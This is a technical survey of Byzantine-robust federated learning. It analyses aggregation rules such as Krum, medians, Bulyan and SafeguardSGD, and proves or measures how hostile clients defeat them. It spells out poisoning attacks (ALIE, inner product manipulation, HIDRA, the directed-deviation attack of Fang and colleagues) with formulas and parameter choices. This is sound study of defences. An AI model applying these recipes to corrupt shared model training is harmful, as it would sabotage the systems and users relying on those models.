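The test in step 3 uses only the distance travelled, so hostile clients have no loss values to falsify. Repeating the attempt helps because the trap is thin. The proof shows that two starting points cannot both be stuck if they are a certain distance apart along the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. A random displacement therefore has a fair chance of landing outside the trap, and the chance that all Q attempts fail falls exponentially with Q. The proof assumes that the attacker cannot predict the server's random numbers, but allows it to know the algorithm and all the data.

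The guarantee concerns the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, whose smallest eigenvalue λ_min is the curvature in the most downward-bending direction. At a typical saddle λ_min is clearly negative, and at a minimum it is at least zero. If ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change from place to place, the output $\tilde w$ satisfies with high probability

$$\|\nabla F(\tilde w)\|\le 4\Delta,\qquad \lambda_{\min}\ge-1900\,(\sqrt\rho+L)\,\Delta^{2/5}d^{1/5}\log\frac{10}{\Delta}.$$

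The saddle example explains the exponent 2/5. A trap extends Δ/λ to either side of a saddle, so it is wider when the curvature λ is weaker. At λ = Δ^{2/5}, the trap extends Δ^{3/5}, and the algorithm's displacement r is also proportional to Δ^{3/5}. With Δ = 0.01, for example, λ ≈ 0.16 and the trap extends about 0.06. The algorithm can escape saddles with curvature stronger than Δ^{2/5} but is not guaranteed to escape weaker ones.

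Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm using only inexact gradients can guarantee a λ_min above −½√Δ. Curvature of this size can stay hidden in a small ripple in the loss, such as Δ^{3/2} sin(x/√Δ). The ripple's slopes are at most Δ, so the attacker can cancel them everywhere, but its curvature reaches −√Δ, which is −0.1 for Δ = 0.01. The paper left open whether an algorithm can improve the exponent of Δ from 2/5 to 1/2.

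For neural networks the constants make the theorem uninformative. If L = ρ = 1, smoothness alone rules out curvature below −1. With a million parameters, the theorem improves on this only when Δ is below about 10⁻¹⁶, though Yin and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants. Their error rates for particular rules are also too large for the theorem, which requires Δ ≤ 1. With 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, 600 examples each, and every hidden constant set to one, Δ is about 4,000 for the median and 4 for iterative filtering, a more elaborate rule that repeatedly removes outlying gradients. *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) keeps the basic approach and aims at the same kind of guarantee while reducing the server's memory use.

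### SafeguardSGD and the use of memory

ByzantinePGD treats each round's error as unavoidable. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) limits the error that hostile clients can accumulate over many rounds. Its algorithm, SafeguardSGD, adds up each client's gradients over a short window of rounds and a long one. In every round, the server looks for a reference client whose sum is close to those of more than half of all clients. It permanently removes any client whose sum is too far from the reference in either window. It then averages the remaining clients' gradients, adds a little random noise and uses the result to update the model.

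Summing a client's gradients over many rounds makes it possible to detect a steady bias that is invisible in a single round. The noise in honest gradients partly cancels, so its sum over T rounds grows like √T, while the sum of a constant bias grows like T. If a hostile client shifts its gradient by 0.3 standard deviations each round, the shift is well within the noise of one round, but after 100 rounds it adds up to 30 standard deviations, while the noise adds up to only 10.

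The same limit helps the model escape saddle points. The proof compares two runs that start at the same saddle point with identical random noise, except that the noise has opposite signs along the direction of steepest downward curvature. That curvature drives the runs apart. Hostile clients that stay within the thresholds cannot keep both runs near the saddle point, so at least one escapes with probability at least 0.98.

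For any target ε, a constant fraction of the models that SafeguardSGD visits have ‖∇F‖ ≤ ε and λ_min ≥ −√ε after

$$T=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d\,(F(w_0)-F^*)}{\varepsilon^4}\left(\frac{f^2}{n^2}+\frac1n\right)\right)$$

rounds, where the notation hides constants and logarithms. Unlike ByzantinePGD, the algorithm has no error floor, because honest clients draw fresh examples in every round and more rounds average out more noise. But the number of rounds can be enormous. With 20 hostile clients in 100, a million parameters, ε = 0.1 and an initial loss 1 above the minimum, the formula gives 500 million rounds. If a small gradient is enough and the curvature does not matter, the factor d disappears and 500 rounds remain.

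The theorem assumes that fewer than half the clients are hostile, that the loss and its gradient are smooth, and that the noise in an honest gradient never exceeds a fixed bound. It also assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. This last assumption is critical in federated training, because an honest client with unusual data deviates from the others in the same direction round after round. The sum of its gradients drifts away linearly, as a hostile client's does, and the server may exclude it permanently.

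Clients must also keep their identities, since a hostile client could otherwise return under a new name with a clean history. Allen-Zhu and colleagues relax this requirement by readmitting all clients at regular intervals, which lets honest and hostile clients exchange identities between resets. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) addresses the harder case where clients switch between honest and hostile during training.

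Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained a 20-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Four of the ten clients were hostile, except in the tests of Krum, which used three, the most Krum can tolerate among ten. Training on the honest clients' gradients alone gave an accuracy of 91.7%. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| What hostile clients send | SafeguardSGD | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median | Krum |
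|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted by 0.3 standard deviations | 91.8 | 21.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| Negative gradient | 92.1 | 22.0 | 59.7 | 70.9 |
| Negative gradient, scaled by 0.6 | 89.3 | 21.4 | 23.1 | 28.7 |

Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the scaled attack to stay below SafeguardSGD's thresholds. The server caught none of the hostile clients, but accuracy fell by only about two points. However, to set the thresholds, the server must first run the task on a client it knows to be honest.

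These results are strong evidence that memory helps but weak evidence about saddles, because none of the attacks is designed to trap the model at one. A version with a single window, which is enough for the gradient guarantee but not for the curvature guarantee, did about equally well in most tests. Allen-Zhu and colleagues also remark that the ordinary noise of stochastic gradients is usually enough to escape saddles in practice. Still, a guarantee for convex losses did not carry over to their network. When they ran an earlier history-based algorithm that has such a guarantee, a simple attack made it exclude most honest clients, diverge or settle on a very poor model.

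### A large change in one parameter

*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* relies on both non-convexity and high dimension. Its attack exploits the fact that distance-based rules such as Krum can miss a huge change in a single parameter, a weakness Bulyan was meant to fix.

With a million parameters and unit noise in each, two honest updates are about √(2d) ≈ 1,414 apart. If an attacker takes an ordinary honest update and adds 100 to one parameter, which is a hundred times the normal noise, its distance from the others becomes √(2d + 100²) ≈ 1,418, an increase of 0.25%.

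Even this slightly larger distance could keep Krum from selecting the hostile update. The attack avoids this by starting from the mean of the honest updates, which has almost no noise. If the attacker adds γ to one parameter of the mean, the result lies about √(d + γ²) from each honest update. This is less than the usual 1,414 between honest updates as long as γ < √d, which is 1,000 in the example. The distance the attacker can shift a single parameter therefore grows like √d, and below that limit the hostile update can look more central than any honest one. With a learning rate of 0.01, a shift of 1,000 moves the parameter by 10 in one round.

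On a strongly convex loss, honest gradients would grow as the attacker moved a parameter away from the minimum, and would pull it back once the attack stopped, but in a neural network they may vanish. Suppose a unit outputs max(0, ax + b) and the attacker drives its bias b to −1,000. For inputs x of ordinary size, the output is 0 and so is the derivative of the loss with respect to b, which leaves honest training with no gradient to repair the unit.

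An experiment in *The Hidden Vulnerability* resembles the push from one valley of the loss to another. Hostile clients attacked a network learning to recognise handwritten digits and stopped after epoch 50, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Under Krum and a geometric-median rule, the model remained ineffective for the other 950 epochs. Under Brute, which averages the n − f updates that lie closest together, the model did not remain ineffective. One would expect such a long failure after the attack with a non-convex loss, but the experiment does not show whether the model was in a poor minimum, at a saddle or on a flat stretch.

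The √d argument does not depend on non-convexity, since it concerns only the distances between updates in one round. The shape of the loss determines whether the damage lasts. Bulyan greatly limits how far an attacker can shift any single parameter, but Baruch and colleagues showed that an attacker can make small changes to many parameters without being detected.

### Measurements of the loss landscape under attack

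Direct measurements of how poisoning changes a network's loss landscape are hard to find. The closest recent papers mostly study other causes of change. *FedVSSAM* (2026) examines federated training that seeks flat minima, where small parameter changes hardly raise the loss. With 100 clients and very uneven data, the low-loss region around a client's model was shifted from the one around the global model. *Robust Federated Learning against Model Perturbation in Edge Networks* (2025) also seeks flat minima, but to protect against accidental parameter disturbances, not hostile clients. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026), a hostile client does reshape the loss, but it does so under plain averaging and to make the global model memorise another client's secret.

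*BadSampler* (2024) plots the global model's loss along the two directions of greatest curvature, with and without an attack on robust federated training. In the attack, hostile clients manipulate how their training data is sampled. The loss surface is smooth and flat without the attack, but under attack it changes much more sharply, and even the path to the local optimum is very uneven. This supports the idea that poisoning leads to worse regions of the loss landscape, but a plot along two directions cannot show which minimum the model has reached or whether honest training would leave it.

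Sharpness is also an ambiguous sign of an attack, because differences between honest clients can produce it. *Improving Generalization in Federated Learning by Seeking Flat Minima* (2022) measured the largest Hessian eigenvalue, the greatest curvature in any direction, in training without attackers. When each client had only a few of the classes, the eigenvalue was at most 14 for the clients' own models and about 94 for the averaged global model. Attributing sharpness to an attack would therefore require comparing it with the sharpness from honest training on equally uneven data.

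*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) makes the most direct claim about saddle points. In its attack, hostile clients add a perturbation at right angles to a reference direction, which they derive from the momentum the server broadcast in the previous round. The paper infers from the training loss that, on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, training under the attack ended at saddle points for every aggregation rule tested. But the loss could also stop falling because training reached a poor minimum or because the attacker cancelled honest progress in every round. Distinguishing these cases would require measuring the honest gradient and the smallest Hessian eigenvalue at the final model.

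## Proofs of failure that hold on convex losses too

Saddle-point traps and lasting pushes from one valley to another can occur only when the loss is non-convex. Researchers have also proved failures that occur even on the parabola ½x², which has only one minimum. These failures come from noise in the honest gradients, aggregation rules that ignore which client sent which update, differences between honest clients' data, and the number of parameters.

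### Noise near convergence

A bound on the aggregation error ensures progress only while the honest gradient g is longer than that bound. If a rule guarantees an error of at most 0.1 and training has reduced the gradient to 0.05, an attacker who can choose any error within that limit can reverse the aggregate. The aggregate then has a negative inner product with g, and the server steps in a direction that increases the loss. *Fall of Empires* calls this inner product manipulation. The paper argues that the earlier distance bounds are correct but not enough to secure training. It proposes calling a rule tolerant only if its expected output never has a negative inner product with g.

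Against the median, hostile clients send values that lie beyond all the honest ones, on the side opposite to the honest mean. If three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3 and two hostile ones send −4 and −2, the honest mean is 0.1 but the median is −0.1. The paper's theorem on the median takes the narrowest honest majority, n = 2f + 1, so that the attacker can make the median equal to the smallest honest value. If the honest noise has a standard deviation of at least σ in every coordinate, then according to the theorem the attack succeeds whenever

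$$\max_k|g_k|\;<\;\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n-f-1}}.$$

As training converges, g approaches zero and σ usually does not, so the condition eventually holds.

The proof does not account for very skewed noise. Suppose each of 13 honest clients sends 1 with probability 5% and 0 otherwise. The mean is 0.05, below the theorem's limit of 0.063, but no hostile values can make the median negative, because it cannot fall below the smallest honest value. For bell-shaped noise, however, the attack works on gradients almost six times as long as the theorem's limit, because the smallest of 13 such values lies on average 1.67σ below the mean.

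This argument does not depend on the loss. Suppose 13 honest and 12 hostile clients train on ½x², whose gradient is x, and the honest gradients have Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. If the hostile clients send −1,000 in every round, the expected median is x − 1.67, so the model settles around 1.67 instead of 0, with a loss 1.39 above the minimum. Batches 100 times as large would reduce the displacement to 0.17. With the original batches but only 5 hostile clients among the 25, it would be 0.31.

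Krum requires the opposite tactic, because it would reject a remote update. All hostile clients send the same small reversed vector, −ε times the honest average $\bar v$. The theorem on Krum assumes n = 2f + 3, so each hostile update has f − 1 identical copies among its n − f − 2 neighbours and only two honest ones. It also assumes that every honest update lies within $\|\bar v\|$ of the average and that no two honest updates are closer together than $\varepsilon\|\bar v\|$. A hostile score is then at most $2(2+\varepsilon)^2\|\bar v\|^2$, and an honest score is at least $(n-f-2)\,\varepsilon^2\|\bar v\|^2$. Krum therefore selects a hostile update whenever

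$$n-f\;>\;\frac{2(2+\varepsilon)^2}{\varepsilon^2}+2.$$

For ε = 0.5 this takes 53 honest clients and 50 hostile ones. The result is consistent with Krum's convergence proof, which for these numbers requires a gradient about 515 times as long as the noise in one update.

The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three hostile clients each send −0.1. Each hostile update scores 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum selects −0.1 although the honest mean is 0.22.

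*Fall of Empires* tested both attacks on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 by 25 clients with batches of 50 images. After a period of normal training, randomly chosen clients in each round sent −ε times the honest average. Twelve clients attacked the median and 11 attacked Krum, the most that each rule can tolerate. The median failed at ε = 0.1 and ε = 10, made no progress at ε = 0, and withstood ε = −10, where the hostile updates exaggerate the honest direction. Krum failed at ε = 0.1, 0.5 and 1 but withstood 10. Blanchard and colleagues had tested Krum with a reversed vector scaled to a large length, which explains why they missed this weakness. The runs confirm that the length of the hostile vector matters as predicted, but they provide no evidence about attacks by a small share of clients.

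Noise can make a robust rule converge to the wrong point even without an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that on some convex problems plain averaging converges to the optimum while the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum do not, however many clients take part. In one of their examples, clients draw z from a skewed distribution with density 3/z⁴ for z ≥ 1 and minimise the average of ½(x − z)². Averaging converges to the mean of z, 1.5, which is the optimum, while the median rule converges to the median of z, about 1.26.

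They also trained a digit classifier on 16 honest clients with batches of one image, making each class half as common as the one before. The two median rules reached at most 75% accuracy, the share of images in the two most common classes, while the trimmed mean was not limited to that level.

### Rules that ignore who sent what

Krum, the medians, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all give the same result whatever order the clients' updates arrive in. Karimireddy and colleagues call an algorithm permutation-invariant if its output stays the same when the updates within each round are shuffled, with a different shuffle each round. Any algorithm that uses only the current round's updates has this property, and so does one that stores past updates without recording who sent them.

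For any such algorithm and any μ > 0, they prove that there is a μ-strongly convex problem, with honest noise of variance at most σ², on which the model after t rounds has an expected excess loss of at least a constant times

$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

provided f ≥ 4(1 + ln t). For 1,000 rounds that means 32 hostile clients. All clients draw from the same distribution, so heterogeneity is not involved.

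The proof constructs two problems that look the same to the server. In problem A, every client is honest and the loss is (μ/2)x² − σ√p·x for a small probability p. A client's gradient is usually μx, but with probability p it is μx − σ/√p. These rare values shift the average gradient and put the optimum at σ√p/μ. In problem B, the loss is (μ/2)x², the optimum is 0, and every honest client sends exactly μx. In each round, the number of hostile clients that send the rare value μx − σ/√p matches the number of clients that would have drawn it in problem A. With p = f/(6n), there are enough hostile clients to do this in every round with probability at least one half.

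With 300 clients, 60 of them hostile in problem B, and σ = μ = 1, p is 1/30. In an average round of either problem, 290 clients send x and 10 send x − 5.48. The optimum is 0.18 in problem A and 0 in problem B. The best compromise is 0.09, which has an excess loss of 0.004 in either problem. If the parabola is flatter, with μ = 0.01, the optima are 18 apart and the excess loss is 0.42. More rounds do not help, because each brings the same mixture of values in both problems.

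A server that records which client sent each value can tell the two problems apart. In problem A, the rare values come from different clients each time, and after 300 rounds there is about a 99% chance that every client has sent at least one. In problem B, 240 clients never send any. Momentum is one way to use this information.

Keeping records helps only if the hostile clients stay the same throughout training. If different clients can be hostile in each round, any client can send the rare values in problem B, and the lower bound then applies to every algorithm. The CIFAR-10 runs in *Fall of Empires* redrew the hostile clients in every round, so the server could not have identified them from its records. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance so that attackers cannot change identity. Registration does not help when the population is large and each phone takes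 part in only a few rounds, because the server then has little history to average.

### Honest minorities that look like attackers

Neither memory nor larger batches help the server to tell an honest client with unusual data from an attacker. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, turned this difficulty into a lower bound for all algorithms. Let G² again be the bound on heterogeneity. For any algorithm there are smooth, μ-strongly convex client losses on which the squared gradient of the final model is at least of order (f/n)G² and its excess loss at least of order

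$$\frac fn\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}.$$

The bound does not depend on how many gradients the clients compute or how long they train.

In an example with ten clients, eight always send x, the gradient of ½x², and two always send x − 1, the gradient of ½(x − 1)². Two of the ten are hostile, and the server is given this number but not their identities. If the hostile clients are the two that send x − 1, the honest optimum is 0. If they are among the eight that send x, the honest clients are six whose loss is smallest at 0 and two whose loss is smallest at 1, so the honest optimum is 0.25.

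The server receives identical messages in both cases, so any answer it gives is at least 0.125 from one of the two optima. If it ignores the pair, it may silence honest people with unusual data, and if it includes them, it may give the attacker a vote. For general n and f, the same construction forces a squared gradient of at least

$$\frac14\cdot\frac{f}{n-2f}\,G^2$$

in one of the two cases. The factor f/(n − 2f) is also the smallest robustness coefficient κ that Allouah and colleagues allow any rule.

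Heterogeneity can also lower the share of hostile clients that any algorithm can tolerate. Suppose the average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean is at most B² times the squared length of that mean, so they can differ more when the mean is large. Every honest gradient is then zero at the optimum, but this agreement is not always enough to locate the optimum.

Let one parameter matter only for a rare word. Six of ten clients never type the word, so their loss is flat in this parameter and they always send 0. Two clients send x, which points towards 0, and two send x − 1,000, which points towards 1,000. One of these pairs is hostile, and nothing in the messages indicates which. The server must be at least 500 from the truth in one of the cases, and the attacker could replace 1,000 with any number. In this example B² = 3 and the hostile share is 20%. With other group sizes,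 the same construction defeats every algorithm at a share of

$$\frac fn=\frac{1}{2+B^2}.$$

This is one half only if B = 0, when all honest gradients are equal. The honest clients' average loss in the example is strongly convex.

Under the same condition, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that training with momentum converges to a true stationary point despite the hostile clients if B² < n/(60cf), where c is a constant that describes the quality of the aggregation rule. With B² = 3 and c = 1, the theorem covers hostile shares below 0.6%. This bound is sufficient but perhaps not necessary, so what happens between 0.6% and 20% remains open.

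An attacker can exploit heterogeneity without sending anything abnormal. In the mimic attack, all hostile clients copy the update of one honest client, which multiplies its weight. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them hostile. In one setting they gave every honest client a random mixture of digits, and in the other they sorted the digits by class before distributing them. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

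| Aggregation | Mixed digits | Sorted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 92.9 | 78.9 |

The network is non-convex in both columns and only the distribution of the data differs, so non-convexity alone cannot explain Krum's collapse. The plain average does better than all three robust rules because five copies of a legitimate update hardly affect it. Centred clipping, which limits how far each update can pull the result, kept 91.5% accuracy on the sorted digits.

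### The price of an error that does not grow with dimension

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean treat each parameter separately, so an attacker can add a small error to each one. With d parameters and an error of size a in each, the total error has length a√d. Zhao and Wan (2023), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, list statistical error rates for both rules, and all of them grow with d. The Tukey median avoids this growth, but no known method computes it in reasonable time when d is large.

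Newer estimators examine the spread of the updates in every direction, not only along each parameter. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, describe the procedure that these estimators share. The server finds the direction in which the updates vary most. If the variance there exceeds a threshold, set at a few times the honest variance, it removes or down-weights the updates that lie far out in that direction, and repeats the check. Hostile updates that move the mean a long way also increase the variance along the direction of the shift, which exposes them. The worst remaining error is proportional to

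$$\sqrt{\frac fn}\;\sigma_{\max},$$

where σ_max is the honest updates' standard deviation in their most variable direction. The coordinate-wise rules have an extra factor of √d in their bounds, which is 1,000 for a million parameters.

An exact search for the most variable direction is too slow for large models because its running time grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that it takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With cubic growth, a single check of a million parameters would take almost five years. Practical versions therefore cut each update into chunks of, say, 1,000 parameters, filter each chunk separately and join the results.

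Chunking makes the error grow with dimension again, which the estimators were meant to prevent. In HIDRA, an attack by Choudhary and colleagues, all hostile clients send the same vector. In each chunk, it lies opposite to the honest mean, as far out as the filter's threshold allows. With a hostile share of 20% and the threshold used in earlier work, √20 times the honest variance, their formula places the vector about 4.5 standard deviations from the honest mean. That moves the chunk's average by about 0.9 standard deviations, and the filter removes nothing. Squared errors add across chunks, so with 1,700 chunks the total error is √1,700, or about 41, times as long as the error in one chunk.

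The HIDRA experiments used small convolutional networks trained on three image datasets with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile. All clients had data from the same distribution, so heterogeneity cannot have caused the failures. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy HIDRA removed when the server used a chunked estimator called Filtering.

| Attacker's knowledge | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
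|---|---|---|---|
| All honest updates | 87 | 70 | 62 |
| Only its own clients' honest updates | 86 | 65 | 26 |

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the full-knowledge attack reduced accuracy from 94% to 7%, while earlier attacks had little effect on the same defence. The measured error grew in proportion to √d, as the analysis predicted. With a hostile share of only 5%, HIDRA reduced accuracy by 74 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. On the other two datasets, accuracy fell most steeply between hostile shares of 10% and 20%.

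Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that a specialised defence could detect HIDRA. They also argue that the computational obstacle is fundamental, but this is less convincing when there are few clients. One hundred updates differ in at most 99 independent directions, so the server can find the one with the most variance from a 100 × 100 table of inner products. With n = 100 clients and d = 10⁶ parameters, this takes about n²d = 10¹⁰ multiplications, which is feasible in every round, and the paper itself gives n²d as the running time of approximate methods. HIDRA defeats the existing chunked defences, but it does not prove that the server must use chunks.

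Filtering whole updates would not eliminate the effect of dimension either. Suppose 80 honest clients send updates with a million parameters, each with noise of standard deviation 1. Every update then lies about 1,000 from the mean, so the variance of the 80 updates in the direction of any one update's deviation is at least 1,000²/80 = 12,500. A threshold that spares honest clients has to be at least that high, which lets hostile clients deviate just as much without being filtered out. The error formula does not include the dimension d, but σ_max is now above 110. Reducing it would require many more clients or much less noise.

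### What a non-convex loss adds

None of these arguments requires the loss to have a second local minimum or a saddle point, but the shape of the loss affects how much harm the errors do. On a strongly convex loss, honest gradients are small only near the optimum, so inner product manipulation begins to work when the model is already good. A neural network can also have small gradients near saddle points and poor minima, where the same attack can keep a model stuck when it has learned little.

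With memoryless aggregation rules, non-convexity can make the harm permanent. In the convex two-problem construction, the hostile values shift the point where training converges, but the model returns to the true optimum once they stop. A similar bias could leave a neural network stuck near a worse local minimum.

Non-convexity's effect on heterogeneity is less clear. Gradients from different groups of clients may point toward different valleys, and an attacker who supports one group could decide which valley the model enters. But large networks often have enough parameters to fit all honest clients' data, so that honest gradients shrink together and a hostile one stands out. When Karimireddy and colleagues enlarged their digit classifier, their measured B² fell. This benefit comes from capacity, so a convex model with enough parameters can have it too.

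Dimension affects the aggregate in the same way regardless of the loss. HIDRA can exploit as many chunks in a linear model with a million parameters as in a neural network of the same size.

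## Experiments with untargeted attacks crafted round by round

Researchers have used the weaknesses behind these proofs to attack ordinary image classifiers. In each round, the hostile clients estimate what the honest clients will send and compute the update that should do the most harm in that round. The three attacks below fit this update to the spread of the honest updates or to the server's aggregation rule, whereas inner product manipulation multiplies the average honest update by a fixed negative number.

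### A shift that hides in the noise

In the attack of Baruch and colleagues, often shortened to ALIE after the paper's title, the hostile clients estimate the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of the honest values for each parameter k. All of them then send

$$v_k=\mu_k+z\,\sigma_k.$$

A large z makes the hostile value easy to reject, and a small one does little damage. The paper looks for the largest z at which the hostile value should still become the median. For this, more than half of all clients must send $v_k$ or something higher. The f hostile clients do so anyway, so they need

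$$s=\left\lfloor \tfrac n2+1\right\rfloor-f$$

honest clients whose values happen to lie above theirs. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. The attacker takes the largest z that satisfies

$$\Phi(z)<\frac{n-s}{n}.$$

With 50 clients, 24 of them hostile, s = 26 − 24 = 2. The limit is then 48/50 = 0.96, which gives z = 1.75.

This formula sets z slightly too high, because it treats all 50 clients as draws from the bell curve although only 26 are honest. On average, only about one of the 26 honest values lies above 1.75 standard deviations, and the attacker needs two. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues wrote the limit as (n − f − s)/(n − f), which counts only honest clients and lowers z to 1.43.

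The experiments used 51 clients with data from the same distribution. On MNIST, 12 clients were hostile and shifted every parameter by z = 1.5 standard deviations. With these numbers, s is 14 and the paper's formula gives a maximum z of about 0.60 (the reviewer's version gives 0.36). Baruch and colleagues present 1.5 as a cautious reduction from 1.75, but 1.75 comes from the example with twice as many hostile clients. On CIFAR-10 they used z = 1 with 20% hostile clients, where the formula gives a maximum of about 0.5. The hostile values were therefore too far out to become the median, so the derivation of z cannot explain why the attack worked.

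The attack did work, however, on a CIFAR-10 network with about a million parameters, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. The paper reports that accuracy fell by 28% with the plain average, 45% with the trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan and 66% with Krum. These must be relative falls, since a model at 59.6% cannot lose 66 percentage points.

A calculation with normally distributed noise gives a better explanation than the median argument. Suppose 41 honest values scatter around 0 with standard deviation 1, and ten hostile clients all send 1. The plain average moves to 10/51, or about 0.2. The trimmed mean in this experiment keeps the 31 values nearest the median, which is about 0.3. It therefore keeps all ten hostile values and discards many of the honest values on the far side that would have balanced them. The result is about 0.5, whereas removing ten values from each end would give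 0.3. Bulyan first selects 31 updates. If these include all ten hostile ones, averaging the 11 values nearest the new median gives about 0.8.

Krum takes over the whole shift if it selects a hostile update. In d dimensions, the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2d, and between a hostile and an honest one it is (1 + z²)d. A hostile update also has f − 1 identical copies at distance zero. Comparing the scores shows that Krum selects it whenever

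$$z^2<\frac{n-3}{n-2f-1}.$$

For ten hostile clients among 51 this allows z up to 1.26, so an attack with z = 1 succeeds.

| Rule | Calculated shift, in standard deviations | Reported fall in accuracy | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5 | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.8 | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1.0 | 66% | 20% |

Larger calculated shifts did more damage. Baruch and colleagues also tested the plain average with all clients shifting their parameters. A shift of 0.5 standard deviations left 28.4% accuracy and a shift of 1 left 20.9%, close to the results for the trimmed mean and Krum. With only two or three hostile clients, the shift limit for Krum is barely above 1, and they report a smaller fall of 33% when 5% of clients were hostile.

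The same calculation fails on MNIST. With 12 hostile clients and z = 1.5, it predicts that Krum will reject the hostile updates, because z exceeds Krum's limit of 1.36, and that the trimmed mean will discard almost all of them. But in the experiment Krum did worst, and the trimmed mean did worse than the plain average. Real updates evidently do not scatter as regularly as independent draws from a normal distribution.

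The plain average did best on both datasets because it dilutes a moderate shift among all the honest updates. It is still unsafe, since one client can destroy the model by sending an enormous vector. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who does not know the server's rule can combine the two attacks. One hostile client sends the enormous vector in case the server averages, and the others send the moderate shift in case it uses a robust rule.

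ALIE needs noise in the honest updates but no heterogeneity. It caused more damage on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, which Baruch and colleagues attribute to greater disagreement between clients on the harder task. The attack does not obviously need a non-convex loss either. On the loss ½x², a bias of half a standard deviation in every round would move the point where training settles by the same amount. The paper tested only neural networks, so it has no comparison with a convex loss.

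### Pushing every parameter backwards

Fang and colleagues formulate the attack as an optimisation problem. Let w be the global model that the server would compute in this round without an attack, and w′ the model it computes with one. For each parameter, $s_k$ is +1 if honest training would increase it in this round and −1 if honest training would decrease it. The hostile clients choose their updates to maximise

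$$\sum_{k=1}^{d}s_k\,(w_k-w'_k).$$

The sum is large if many parameters end up far behind where honest training would have put them. Fang and colleagues call maximising this sum the directed deviation goal. They also tried maximising the distance between w and w′ regardless of direction. For logistic regression on MNIST, this undirected attack left the error at 10% under the trimmed mean and 12% under the median, no higher than without an attack. The directed attack raised these errors to 52% and 29%. A large displacement is not enough to do harm against these two rules, perhaps because it sometimes moves a parameter in the direction honest training would. Against Krum, the undirected attack caused slightly more error than the directed one, 87% compared with 80%.

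For Krum, the exact problem is too hard to solve, so the attacker simplifies it. One hostile client proposes the model

$$w'_1=w_{\text{old}}-\lambda s,$$

where $w_{\text{old}}$ is the global model from the previous round, s is the vector of signs and λ is the distance by which every parameter moves backwards. The other hostile clients send nearly identical models to lower its Krum score. The attacker starts with a λ that is provably too large and halves it until Krum selects the proposal.

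The upper bound for λ shows how this attack relates to ALIE. If honest updates scatter independently with the same standard deviation in each parameter, the bound for 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, is about 1.6 standard deviations plus the typical size of an honest change. The bound does not shrink as the model grows, so the attacker can shift each parameter by about as much in a model with a million parameters as in one with a thousand.

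Fang and colleagues have an exact solution for the trimmed mean. If honest training would increase a parameter, every hostile client sends a value below the lowest honest one, and if it would decrease the parameter, they send values above the highest. For example, if the honest values for an increasing parameter lie between −0.2 and 0.5, the hostile clients draw theirs at random from between −0.4 and −0.2. Values below −0.4 would not change the result and would make the clients easier to detect.

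When 20 of 100 clients are hostile, the server trims their values and the 20 highest honest ones, then averages the remaining 60. If the honest values are normally distributed, this average is 0.42 standard deviations below the honest mean. The same attack moves the median by only 0.30 standard deviations.

An attacker with partial knowledge first trains honestly on its own clients' data and guesses the signs from the average of their models. With 20 hostile clients out of 100, it guessed correctly for 76% of the parameters in a network trained with the trimmed mean. The attacker targets Krum by treating its honestly trained models as a sample of all clients' models. It targets the coordinate-wise rules by setting its values three to four estimated standard deviations from the mean, which should put them beyond all the honest values.

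### The same attack on a convex and a non-convex model

Fang and colleagues trained a logistic regression, whose loss is convex, and a small convolutional network on MNIST, each with 20 hostile clients out of 100. About half of each client's images showed one digit, and the rest were spread over the other nine. The table shows test error in per cent, averaged over 50 trials whose results varied very little.

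| Model and rule | No attack | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Krum | 14 | 72 | 80 |
| Network, Krum | 11 | 75 | 77 |
| Logistic regression, trimmed mean | 12 | 23 | 52 |
| Network, trimmed mean | 6 | 14 | 23 |
| Logistic regression, median | 13 | 19 | 29 |
| Network, median | 6 | 28 | 32 |

The logistic regression has no poor local minima or saddle points, yet the attack raised its error by 66 percentage points under Krum and by 40 under the trimmed mean. Failures as large as those in neural networks therefore do not require a non-convex loss. The attack also did not consistently do more damage to the neural network, whose loss is non-convex. With full knowledge, it raised the network's error by 66 points under Krum, the same as for the logistic regression. The network's increase was smaller under the trimmed mean (17 points compared with 40)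 but larger under the median (26 compared with 16).

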